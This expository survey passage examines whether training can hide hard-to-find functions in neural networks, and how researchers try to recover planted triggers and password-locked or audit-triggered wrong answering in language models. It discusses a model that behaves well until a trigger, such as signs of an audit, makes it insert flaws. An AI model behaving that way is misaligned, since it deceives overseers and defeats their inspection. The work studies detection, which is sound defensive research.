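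Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explain why. Write each of $d$ input bits as $+1$ or $-1$, so that a parity is the product of some of them. Let $h(x)$ be the parity that the network should learn and $p_w(x)$ the output of the network with weights $w$. For the loss $\frac12(p_w(x)-h(x))^2$, the gradient is

$$\mathbb E_x\big[(p_w(x)-h(x))\,\nabla p_w(x)\big].$$

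The target affects it only through $\mathbb E_x[h(x)\nabla p_w(x)]$, which measures how well the target correlates with the changes that small adjustments to the weights would make. As in the statistical-query bound, the $2^d$ possible parities are uncorrelated with one another. No function can correlate strongly with many of them, because the squares of its correlations with all $2^d$ add up to its own mean square. If the target is a random parity, the variance of the gradient across targets is therefore at most

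$$\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $G^2$ is the mean squared length of $\nabla p_w(x)$. In other words, the gradient is almost the same whichever parity the network is supposed to learn.

With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than about $G/33{,}000$. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the batch would need about a billion examples to reduce the sampling error to that size. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ neurons did no better than chance at around 30 bits after a reasonable training time. Gaussian elimination would find the same parity from slightly more than 30 examples.

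The bound holds for every architecture, but only for a parity chosen at random. If the designer knows the parity in advance, a suitable architecture can make it learnable. The usual lower bounds for statistical queries have the same limitation, since they show only that each algorithm fails on some parity. In practice, networks also struggle with the fixed parity of all the input bits. Shoshani and Shamir proved a result that covers this case for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. For any fixed parity over enough bits, the gradient is so small at nearly all weights that training amounts to a random walk.

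Their theorem applies only at large sizes. With 3,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden neurons, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it covers only parities of at least about 2,300 bits. For the parity of all 3,000 inputs, the correlation between the network's output and the right answer is less than $10^{-72}$. In experiments, training fails at far smaller sizes.

Parities are not the only functions with this property. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for periodic functions of a weighted sum, even with well-behaved inputs such as Gaussian ones. A cosine shows what the loss looks like. Suppose the target is $\cos(v\cdot x)$, the model computes $\cos(w\cdot x)$, and $v$ and $w$ are both long. The mean squared error is then about

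$$1-e^{-\|w-v\|^2/2}-e^{-\|w+v\|^2/2}.$$

The loss is 0 at $w=v$, 0.39 at a distance of 1 from $v$, and 0.999996 at a distance of 5. The landscape is nearly flat except for two narrow pits, and it has no bad local minima to trap gradient descent. The slope gives no useful information until $w$ is already close to one of the pits.

### Parities that networks do learn

The difficulty shrinks if the parity involves only a few bits. Thirty bits have about a billion possible parities, but only 4,060 of these involve exactly three bits, so by the same argument the signal can be much stronger.

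Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 combinations of architecture and activation function, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every setting, with at least one learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$ for $k$ relevant bits out of $n$, although the growth became steeper for larger $n$. No known algorithm does much better when some labels are wrong.

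In most runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Two findings suggest that the network was not just searching at random until it got lucky. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

The gradient explains the steady progress. For a ReLU neuron, the gradient of the weight on input $i$ depends on how well the neuron's on-off state correlates with the target parity multiplied by $x_i$. If $i$ is one of the $k$ relevant bits, the multiplication cancels it and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise, it adds a bit and gives a parity of $k+1$ bits. Correlations with smaller parities tend to be larger, so the relevant weights receive slightly different updates from the rest, and the difference accumulates. Barak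 and colleagues could measure this progress in the weights before the error improved. Someone inspecting the weights could therefore see a function forming before it affected the network's behaviour.

The number of steps still rises steeply with the size of the parity. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of limited width and depth need at least about $d^{k-1}$ steps for a parity of $k\ge2$ bits out of $d$. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 steps for two bits out of 1,000, a million for three and $10^{27}$ for ten.

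Training data can remove this obstacle by showing intermediate results. The parity of 100 bits is a chain of 99 two-bit parities, each combining the running result with one more bit. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a single update can teach an idealised transformer all the steps of such a chain when its training data writes them out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar effect in a network that had to report the parity of the slopes of lines in a group of pictures. When they also trained it on each slope separately, it learned much faster than a network trained only on the final answer, which made no progress for larger groups.

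### Whether training could install a hard function

These results suggest that training on inputs and final answers cannot easily teach a network a function such as a large, unknown parity. A person has to insert the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, and ordinary training has no obvious way to do the same. This weakens the precedent from random problems, because the functions most like a cryptographic secret are the hardest for gradient descent to reach. The functions that training does reach may still be hard to find in the weights.

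*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that the inference fails for some networks. Abbe and Sandon constructed starting weights from which stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step, can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The weights form a general-purpose computer, and the gradient updates supply its data and change its memory. The network can therefore run Gaussian elimination to learn a parity over any number of bits. The starting weights do not depend on the function to be learned, and the construction tolerates moderate noise.

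Batch size matters because averaging over many examples destroys the information that elimination needs. Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy gradient descent on the full distribution of examples cannot learn random parities, whatever its starting weights. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) showed that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any learner that uses examples if the rounding error in the gradient is small enough relative to the batch size. If the error is too large, it can do no more than a learner that uses statistical queries.

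Ordinary training does not start from such weights. Abbe and Sandon conjectured that a network with random starting weights would fail on functions that random networks barely correlate with, even without noise. Their construction shows that any proof that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn these functions must restrict the starting weights. This may matter for large models, because developers often continue training from weights that earlier training produced. Those weights are not random, although nobody has shown that they resemble the construction.

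### Landscapes around pseudorandom functions

Pseudorandom functions are easy to compute, but no efficient test can distinguish them from random functions. An informal, unproven conjecture is that the loss around any weights encoding such a function oscillates so strongly that gradient descent gets stuck or wanders for an exponentially long time.

Part of the conclusion follows without the conjecture, namely that efficient training from ordinary starting weights cannot learn a pseudorandom function from examples. If it could, the trained network's correct predictions would distinguish the function from a random one, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness. The shape of the loss landscape remains uncertain, as does whether gradient descent would fail even if it started close to the right weights.

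Evidence from simpler functions gives some support for oscillation near the solution, but farther away the problem may be that there is no slope to follow. The cosine example is flat almost everywhere and steep only near the solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proved that a transformer (the architecture behind language models) must be at a very steep minimum if it computes a function that depends strongly on many input bits. In experiments, the minima for parity became steeper as inputs grew longer, while those for majority, which is 1 when most bits are 1, hardly changed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that found a strongly oscillating loss close to certain key parameters when a transformer computes parity.

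Weaker generators give a partial test. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, used permuted congruential generators, which many programs use for simulations but which are not meant for cryptography. Such a generator updates a hidden number by

$$s_i=(as_{i-1}+c)\bmod m$$

and scrambles some of its bits to produce each output. The transformers had to predict the next output from the previous ones, for values of $a$ and $c$ that never occurred in training. They succeeded for moduli $m$ up to $2^{22}$, and reached 90% accuracy after seeing about $\frac12\sqrt m$ outputs, or roughly 1,000 at the largest size.

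From $m=2^{20}$ upwards, training on the target generator alone stalled for all 75,000 steps. Training worked when the network started from weights learned on a smaller modulus and saw a few of the easier sequences early on. A function that training fails to reach from random weights can therefore be reachable from better ones. The generators in these experiments are still much smaller than those used in practice. The default generator in the NumPy software library has a 128-bit state, and if the same scaling held, a transformer would need about $9\times10^{18}$ outputs to predict it.

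### Solutions that algorithms find

Even when training succeeds, the result may not be typical of the weights that fit the data. The clearest example is the binary perceptron, the network with weights of $+1$ and $-1$ discussed earlier. Here its $n$ weights must give the right labels to $m$ random data points, and the labels are random too. By symmetry, we can absorb the labels into the data. The task is then to find a list of signs $\sigma$ for which

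$$g_a\cdot\sigma\ge0\qquad\text{for } a=1,\dots,m,$$

where each $g_a$ is a list of $n$ random numbers. Solutions almost always exist if $m/n$ is below about 0.833, and almost never exist above it.

Most solutions are isolated. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that, for every positive ratio $m/n$, all but a vanishing fraction of solutions differ from every other solution in at least a fixed fraction of their signs. Physicists had predicted this decades earlier, but mathematicians had proved it only for symmetric versions of the model.

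A rough calculation shows why close neighbours are rare. Take 10,000 weights and 3,000 data points. In a typical solution, some of the sums $g_a\cdot\sigma$ are only just above zero, so changing the sign of one weight can push them below it. Each constraint has about a 0.6% chance of failing after such a change, so about 19 of the 3,000 fail on average. If we treat the constraints as independent, the chance that none fails is about one in 200 million. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 possible changes gives another solution is then about one in 20,000.

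A local search has no way to improve gradually toward an isolated solution, because no chain of nearby solutions leads to it. Yet efficient algorithms solve the problem at some ratios of data points to weights. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) cites an algorithm by Jo and Lee that works for every ratio below 0.327, or up to about 3,270 data points for 10,000 weights. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) notes that no known efficient algorithm works close to the limit of 0.833.

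In 2015, Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed an explanation based on calculations from statistical physics: a tiny fraction of the solutions lie in large, dense regions, and the algorithms find those. In *Binary perceptron* (2021), Abbe, Li and Sly proved part of this for small ratios. They showed that some solutions form a connected cluster, where one can move between solutions by changing one sign at a time without violating a constraint. Some solutions in the cluster disagree on nearly all their signs.

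They also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in about $n^2$ steps:

1. Set most of the weights arbitrarily.
2. Find the data points whose sums are furthest from satisfying their constraints.
3. Set the next block of weights by a majority vote among those data points.
4. Repeat with fewer data points and smaller blocks until all the weights are set.

The explanation also requires that algorithms cannot find the isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved this for stable algorithms in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*. A stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. A less reliable stable algorithm might still find isolated solutions, but with probability at most about 0.842.

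Li and Schoenbach obtained a stronger result for online algorithms, which see the numbers belonging to one weight at a time and must fix its sign before seeing the next. The chance that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution goes to zero as $n$ grows, even with unlimited computing time. Towards the end, the signs already chosen permit at most one isolated solution, so the algorithm would have to pick the only correct sign for each of the last few weights without knowing the numbers still to come.

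In this model, then, a theorem about typical solutions would be misleading about the solutions that algorithms find. But the labels are random, so the perceptron can only memorise them. Real data contain regularities that may favour other solutions. Abbe and colleagues left open whether similar clusters matter for learning in more general networks. A solution that is easy to find may still be hard to interpret, since its weights result from many votes over random numbers.

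Physicists have also asked whether training behaves like a glass, a material that settles more and more slowly because it cannot reach its lowest-energy arrangement. In 2018, Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues tracked how far the weights of image classifiers moved between different times in training, and compared the results with models of glasses. Networks with too few parameters for their task behaved much like glasses. Networks with more parameters than they needed also slowed down, but they did so because the loss landscape became flat in more and more directions. Once their loss was close to zero, they drifted along the bottom of the landscape. This suggests that the landscapes of large networks differ from those of the random models that make glassy systems hard to optimise. The experiments did not include modern language models.

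### A bias towards simple functions

Random starting weights already favour some functions over others. One measure of a function's complexity is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own. Every input to a parity over all $N$ bits has sensitivity $N$, while almost every input to majority has sensitivity 0, because flipping one bit changes the result only if the vote is nearly tied.

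Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs of low sensitivity once the inputs are long enough. The theorem assumes that the transformer answers with at least a fixed margin of confidence at every input length. Weights that compute parity under this assumption have zero volume in the space of all weights, so a random draw almost surely misses them. The same is true of some functions that most people would call simple. One example is the function that returns the first bit, which is excluded because flipping that bit always changes the answer.

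The theorem also applies only to very long inputs. For a transformer with four layers and 512 numbers per position, it requires about $N^{59}$ inputs of sensitivity 0. There are only $2^N$ inputs, so $N$ must be above roughly 530. For shorter inputs, the evidence comes from experiments, in which Kövér and colleagues found that random transformers mostly had inputs of very low sensitivity and that training did not remove this bias. The transformers reliably learned the majority function.

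The bias can help or hurt. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) cites earlier findings that transformers are robust to wrong labels, but argues that the same bias makes some functions harder for them to learn when the inputs contain errors.

Low average sensitivity does little to rule out rare bad behaviour. Suppose a network behaves badly on exactly one string of 100 bits and well on all the others. That string has sensitivity 100, each of its 100 neighbours has sensitivity 1, and every other string has sensitivity 0. The average is about $1.6\times10^{-28}$, compared with about 8 for majority, so by this measure a function with a single secret trigger is among the simplest. Testing random inputs would almost certainly miss the trigger, but someone reading the weights might find it easily if one neuron responded only to that string.

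### Spectra of trained weights

Researchers have also compared trained weights directly with random ones. A layer's weights form a matrix, and the matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along certain perpendicular directions. If a large square matrix has $n$ rows and independent random entries of variance $1/n$, its singular values follow a predictable distribution between 0 and 2. Departures from this distribution are evidence that training has changed the matrix.

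Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney made this comparison for image classifiers in 2018. In smaller and older networks, most singular values followed the random prediction and a few large ones lay outside it. In larger, more modern networks, the distribution had a long tail with no clear boundary between the two groups. Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow later examined finer statistics, such as the gaps between neighbouring singular values and their associated directions. Most were indistinguishable from random, and the exceptions belonged to the largest singular values. They also disputed that the long tails generally follow a power law.

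The smallest singular values, like the largest, seem to hold some of what a network has learned, rather than just noise left over from the starting weights. In later work on pretrained language models, the same three researchers found that values at both ends of the spectrum departed from the random prediction. Setting these values to zero damaged the models' ability to predict text far more than zeroing values from the random-looking middle.

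A random-looking spectrum can still hide something that the network has learned. Take a random matrix $W$ with 10,000 rows and columns and add a weak pattern,

$$W+0.5\,uv^\top,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1. The pattern makes the layer respond to activity along $v$ by producing activity along $u$. Its strength of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1 at which such a pattern produces a separate large singular value, so the largest one stays at about 2. But someone who knows $u$ and $v$ can compute $u^\top(W+0.5\,uv^\top)v$. Chance alone gives a value with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the pattern stands out by about 50 standard deviations. The spectrum misses it because singular values do not record which directions matter.

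A weight matrix's singular values are little help in judging whether the matrix is readable, because rotating a layer's inputs or outputs leaves every singular value unchanged. For example, a matrix that copies each neuron's activity to the next layer has the same singular values as a random rotation that mixes all the neurons together.

Cumulant propagation works well on wide, shallow networks whose singular values match the random prediction, so randomness in the weights does not make a network hard to analyse. The networks that encode logical formulas are hard to verify even though their weights are highly regular and take only a few values.

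## Attempts to recover what ordinary training has put into a network

In 2025, three AI safety researchers, Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak, asked why it is so hard to find an input that would make a language model misbehave. They imagined a model that behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one, for example by inserting a security hole into a program. The model may be behaving well now so that it can act differently later, in which case it contains, in some sense, information about what the second context looks like. That context is a string of text, and anyone can check a candidate by running the model on it, but no existing method reliably finds the string.

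The string may not be stored in the weights, because a model might decide how to behave only after reasoning about each situation. It is also unclear which strings should count. With enough optimisation, an input can make almost any language model produce almost any output, so some bad input nearly always exists. Irving and his co-authors wanted to exclude such jailbreaks but conceded that it is difficult to write a definition that does so.

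Experiments with known triggers avoid both problems, because the experimenter can count how often a method finds the right answer.

### Sixteen secret strings

An unreviewed forum post from June 2026 reports a small version of the problem. The networks were trained to give a high output for 16 secret bit strings and a low output for all others. They had about the same number of parameters, but varied in depth from one to three hidden layers and used one of four activation functions: ReLU, its square, or one of two that multiply pairs of signals (bilinear and SwiGLU). The weights came from ordinary gradient descent, and nobody disguised them.

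The experimenters trained the networks in two ways. In balanced training, half of the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In near-miss training, half were random strings, and the program made the other half by picking a secret and flipping each bit with a fixed probability. The program labelled the result a secret only if it exactly matched one of the 16. Both methods worked. When they ran the networks on every possible string, no more than about five other strings produced an output as high as the lowest output for a secret, and usually none did.

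They then tried to recover the secrets by changing an input to raise the output. The simplest method starts from a random string, flips one bit at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the output. A variant also flips pairs of bits. Other methods follow the gradient or start from strings based on the signs of the neurons' weights. The table gives the average number of secrets, out of 16, that the best method found.

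| Activation | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 | Balanced, 3 | Near-miss, 1 layer | Near-miss, 2 | Near-miss, 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best method found at least 9.5 secrets at every depth with balanced training, but between 0.25 and 2 with near-misses and three layers.

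Near-misses probably matter because training on them penalises high outputs for strings close to a secret. A random 34-bit string differs from any given secret in about 17 places, so balanced training almost never includes a string that is only one or two bits off. The network can then give such strings a fairly high output without increasing its training error, and a search can use those outputs to move towards the secret.

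In networks with one hidden layer, near-misses hardly protected the secrets. A short calculation suggests why. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$. If a string $x$ differs from a secret $s$ in $d$ of its $n$ bits, then $s\cdot x=n-2d$, so the neuron

$$\max(0,\ s\cdot x-n+1)$$

outputs 1 for the secret and 0 for every other string. Sixteen such neurons would recognise the secrets perfectly. Climbing on the output would fail, because the output is 0 almost everywhere, but anyone could read the secrets from the signs of the weights. The trained one-layer networks were partly like this. The signs alone gave about five of the 16 secrets, compared with at most 0.5 in deeper networks.

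Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The post describes strings of at least 34 bits, but it gives the search budget as about 2% of the compute needed to run the network on all $2^{28}$ inputs. It also says that random guessing with this budget would find about 0.3 secrets out of 16, which is right for 28-bit strings. For 34-bit strings, the figure would be only about 0.005, and the result of 0.5 for squared ReLU with three layers would be about 100 times better than chance instead of barely better. Until someone checks the string length, it is unclear whether the searches failed completely or only did poorly.

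### Reading the secrets from the weights

The same experimenters trained a transformer to read secrets from a network's weights. They produced thousands of networks with known secrets, gave the transformer each network's weights one neuron at a time, and trained it to assign the secrets a high probability. They then tested it on new networks. The table compares the secrets among its most probable guesses with those found by a search that started from the signs of the neurons' weights.

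| Networks | Reader, top 16 guesses | Reader, top 1,024 | Search from the neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 48-bit secrets, one layer | 7.17 | 10.47 | 15.74 |
| 34-bit secrets, three layers | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 64-bit secrets, three layers | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.68 |

The 64-bit result is far better than chance, since 1,024 random guesses would include one of the secrets with a probability of about $10^{-15}$. Three-layer weights can therefore contain some secrets in a readable form. But within a single network, the reader's uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to about 12 unknown bits out of 64 for the easiest secret and about 58 for the hardest.

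The reader did worse on the shorter 34-bit secrets, but those networks were half as wide as the 64-bit ones and their training put less emphasis on the secrets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The 34-bit reader also memorised its training examples. Its score on those networks kept rising while its score on new ones fell, so more examples might help. In preliminary tests on one-layer networks, readers with more layers recovered more secrets.

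These failures are weak evidence of hardness, because they involve a few methods at a few sizes. Random strings are also an extreme case, because knowing 40 bits of a random secret does not help anyone guess the other 24. A trigger such as "signs that an audit is under way" has a meaning that an inspector might guess. And anyone with the training data can look up the secrets.

### Neurons that rarely switch

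Depth causes a different difficulty for an attacker who can only submit inputs and see which class the network chooses. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, and the linear function changes wherever a neuron switches on or off. The boundary between two classes is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at bends. An attack by Carlini and others finds these bends, identifies the neuron that caused each one, and recovers the weights layer by layer. They claimed that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

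This claim assumes that every neuron switches between on and off reasonably often. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested the assumption on 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, which they had trained to classify small images. They fed the networks random inputs and measured how often each neuron was on. In each layer, they found the neuron least often on and the neuron least often off. The probability of the first being on and the probability of the second being off both fell exponentially with depth.

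The same thing happened in an untrained network, so training cannot be the only cause. In random ReLU networks, the representations of different inputs become more correlated with depth, which may explain why deep neurons respond to nearly all inputs in the same way.

Neurons that are almost always on hinder the attack, but those that are almost always off do not, because they contribute nothing to later layers. A neuron that is almost always on affects everything after it, and the attacker cannot learn its weights without finding an input that switches it off. If only one input in $10^{12}$ does so, this takes on the order of $10^{12}$ queries. Ignoring the neuron introduces an error into the next layer's weights. In the experiments, collecting more bends reduced this error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

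None of this matters to someone who has the network's weights, because they can read the neuron's directly. They may still have to search for an input that switches the neuron off, but they can follow the gradient.

Ito and colleagues also offer the attacker a workaround that uses bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy behaves like the original as long as the rarely switching neurons stay in their usual state. This is good enough for stealing a model but not for inspecting one, since the copy may be wrong on the very inputs an inspector cares about, the rare ones.

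### Passwords in language models

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, set a test closer to Irving's question. They used language models trained by ordinary fine-tuning to behave abnormally when the prompt contained a trigger. Three of the models answered science questions incorrectly if given a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The inspector knew what the bad behaviour was and had to find the password.

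The main search method, evolutionary prompt optimisation, favours fluent text and uses gradients to choose which token (a word or part of a word) to replace. It found the one-word password in 5.1% of cases, while an older gradient method that ignores fluency found it in 2.5%. Neither found the two-word or three-word password. Graham and colleagues suggest that replacing one token at a time inevitably works poorly when the right tokens don't improve the score until the whole phrase is present.

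The one-word failure is not due to computational hardness, because these models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a program could find the word by trying them all. There are about 66 billion combinations of two tokens and about $1.7\times10^{16}$ of three, so a search over three tokens needs some guidance.

Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. Searching for inputs that made wrong answers more likely never produced text resembling the trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. They searched for inputs that moved the activity in this direction, and the inputs they found produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the search did not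 discover the trigger independently. But the result shows that the same search method can succeed with a better target than the final answer.

The searches also found inputs that caused a bad output without the trigger, for instance by switching to a different question. An inspector who found such an input for an unfamiliar model could not tell whether a more important trigger remained.

Some memorised secrets are much easier to extract. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes efficient ways to recover unique sequences, such as credit card numbers, from text-generating models trained without safeguards against memorisation. Such a model gives a probability for each possible next symbol. If the correct digit is the most probable at every step, a search can recover a 16-digit number one digit at a time, comparing ten options at each step instead of testing $10^{16}$ complete numbers. By contrast,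 the networks that recognised secret strings accepted or rejected only whole strings, and training on near misses made them reject strings that were almost right.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary image classifiers often have triggers of their own. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 image and language models that they had downloaded from the internet. They looked for a fixed change that would make a model misclassify most inputs but would not mislead a person. When the change is a patch on an image $x$, the altered image is

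$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta,$$

where $m$ determines which pixels to replace, $\delta$ gives their new values, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Gradient descent adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ so that the model chooses a target class, with a penalty for large patches.

The search found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. In one well-known classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a model that classifies film reviews, the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute the triggers mainly to the composition of the training data.

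This search had two advantages over the search for a secret string. First, any trigger of the right kind would do, and many probably existed. Second, a partly optimised patch already fools the model on some images, so gradient descent can improve it gradually. The result does not show that the method would find a particular trigger or every trigger. Existing scanners, designed for deliberate backdoors, found at most 65 triggers in the same models, so a model that passes one scanner may still have many triggers.

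### Tokens that training left out

The weights alone can suggest where to look for some flaws. A language model's vocabulary usually comes from a separate program that analyses a different collection of text, so some tokens rarely occur in the model's own training data. One such token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", became known for causing strange outputs. Land and Bartolo developed a way to find these tokens automatically in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024).

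A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the input embedding of a token that never appears drifts towards zero. Without weight decay, it keeps its small starting value. The pattern is different in models that use the same embeddings for input and output. For those models, Land and Bartolo compare each embedding with those of tokens known to be unused, because training pushes the embeddings of unused tokens in a similar direction.

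They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by asking the model to repeat them. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every such prompt. For one open model, OLMo, they could check the method against the training data. The measures taken from the weights closely followed how often each token appeared in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they tested all 49,575 tokens, the model failed to repeat 191. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens found 175 of these, or 92%, with a fiftieth of the tests.

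The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on how well the vocabulary matches the training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary was built from the model's own training data, but 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B.

This work recovers information from the weights of a commercial-scale model, but the task is unusually easy because every token has its own row of numbers, training affects these rows predictably, and there are few enough tokens to test them all. A trigger made up of several common words has no row of its own, so it could not be tested for in this way.

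### Algorithms inside small networks

Researchers have also recovered a complete algorithm from weights. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that the result wraps around to 0 at 113. They found that it represents numbers as angles on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. The network computes the sines and cosines of $\omega_k a$ and $\omega_k b$ and combines them with identities such as

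$$\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_k a\cos\omega_k b-\sin\omega_k a\sin\omega_k b.$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by roughly

$$\sum_k\cos\omega_k(a+b-c),$$

where $k$ runs over a few frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score only 0.0015 less. With several frequencies, a wrong answer would have to come close to the maximum for all of them at once, so the correct answer wins more clearly.

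Nobody told the network to use this method. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that it does by examining the weights and by measuring how performance changed when they removed particular frequencies. During training, the network first memorised its examples, then the circular algorithm grew stronger, and later the memorised answers faded. This shift from memorisation to a rule may partly explain why the final network is readable. A list of random secrets has no rule that could replace memorisation.

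A network trained on an exact task can still be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, meant as a challenge for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to 4o4-ai, the team does not claim a nearly complete understanding of any model with more than 32 parameters. The transformer that learned modular addition is much bigger than any model in the collection.

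The two results are not directly comparable, because the center sets a demanding standard for full understanding. But they show that a network's size does not reliably predict how readable it is. Modular addition has a neat mathematical form that an investigator can recognise in the weights. Gradient descent may solve other exact tasks through many small approximations that do not match any known algorithm.

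### Proofs about trained networks

An explanation of a network can also shorten a proof about it. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible list always provides such a proof, but there are $64^4$, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A proof that uses knowledge of how the network works can cover many lists at once.

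Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies with different trade-offs between length and precision. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was unstructured noise. A trained weight matrix may consist of a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks random. The pattern shortens the proof, but the proof must still either check the remainder in detail, which makes it longer, or assume its worst-case effect, which makes the bound looser.

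For example, suppose 1,000 leftover terms, each either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, affect the score of an answer. If their signs are effectively random, their sum is typically about 0.3, so the network is nearly always right when the correct answer leads by 1. A proof that assumes all the terms have the same sign must allow for an error of 10, which is too large to guarantee that the correct answer wins. The problem grows when one layer's error bound feeds into the next.

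Proving that such terms never combine badly is a certification task, and it is the part of these experiments that most resembles the random problems. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, too, the best known efficient proof gives a bound well above the true maximum for a random matrix. But nobody has shown that the remainder in a trained network is random enough for those results to apply.

### Estimating rare outputs

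Sometimes an inspector needs only the probability of a bad output, not an example or a proof. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes tests of methods for estimating how often a transformer with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token when its input consisted of independent random tokens. The true probabilities ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, and each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would produce the most common of these events 0.7 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

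The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution and $A$ is the set of inputs that cause the event, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[x\in A]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1_A(x)\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1_A(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the event requires three particular tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so that its total probability is $10^{-9}$. If $q$ raises each probability to one-half, an eighth of the samples show the event. Each of these counts as $(0.001/0.5)^3=8\times10^{-9}$, and the average is again $10^{-9}$.

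The method therefore depends on finding a good $q$, and the researchers used the model's gradients to find one. One version, which gives each position in the text its own token probabilities, did better on the smaller models. Another version takes a random walk through whole inputs and can account for interactions between tokens. It did better on the larger models, where such interactions probably matter more. But if the event becomes more likely only once all the required tokens are present, the gradients give neither version much guidance, and the estimate may be zero.

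An alternative fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extends it to rare cases. One such method splits the activity just before the output into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, but it does not require finding an input that causes the rare event.

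Estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows an efficient way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as about $2^{-256}$. Like other heuristic estimates, this one could be wrong if the function has a pattern nobody has noticed.

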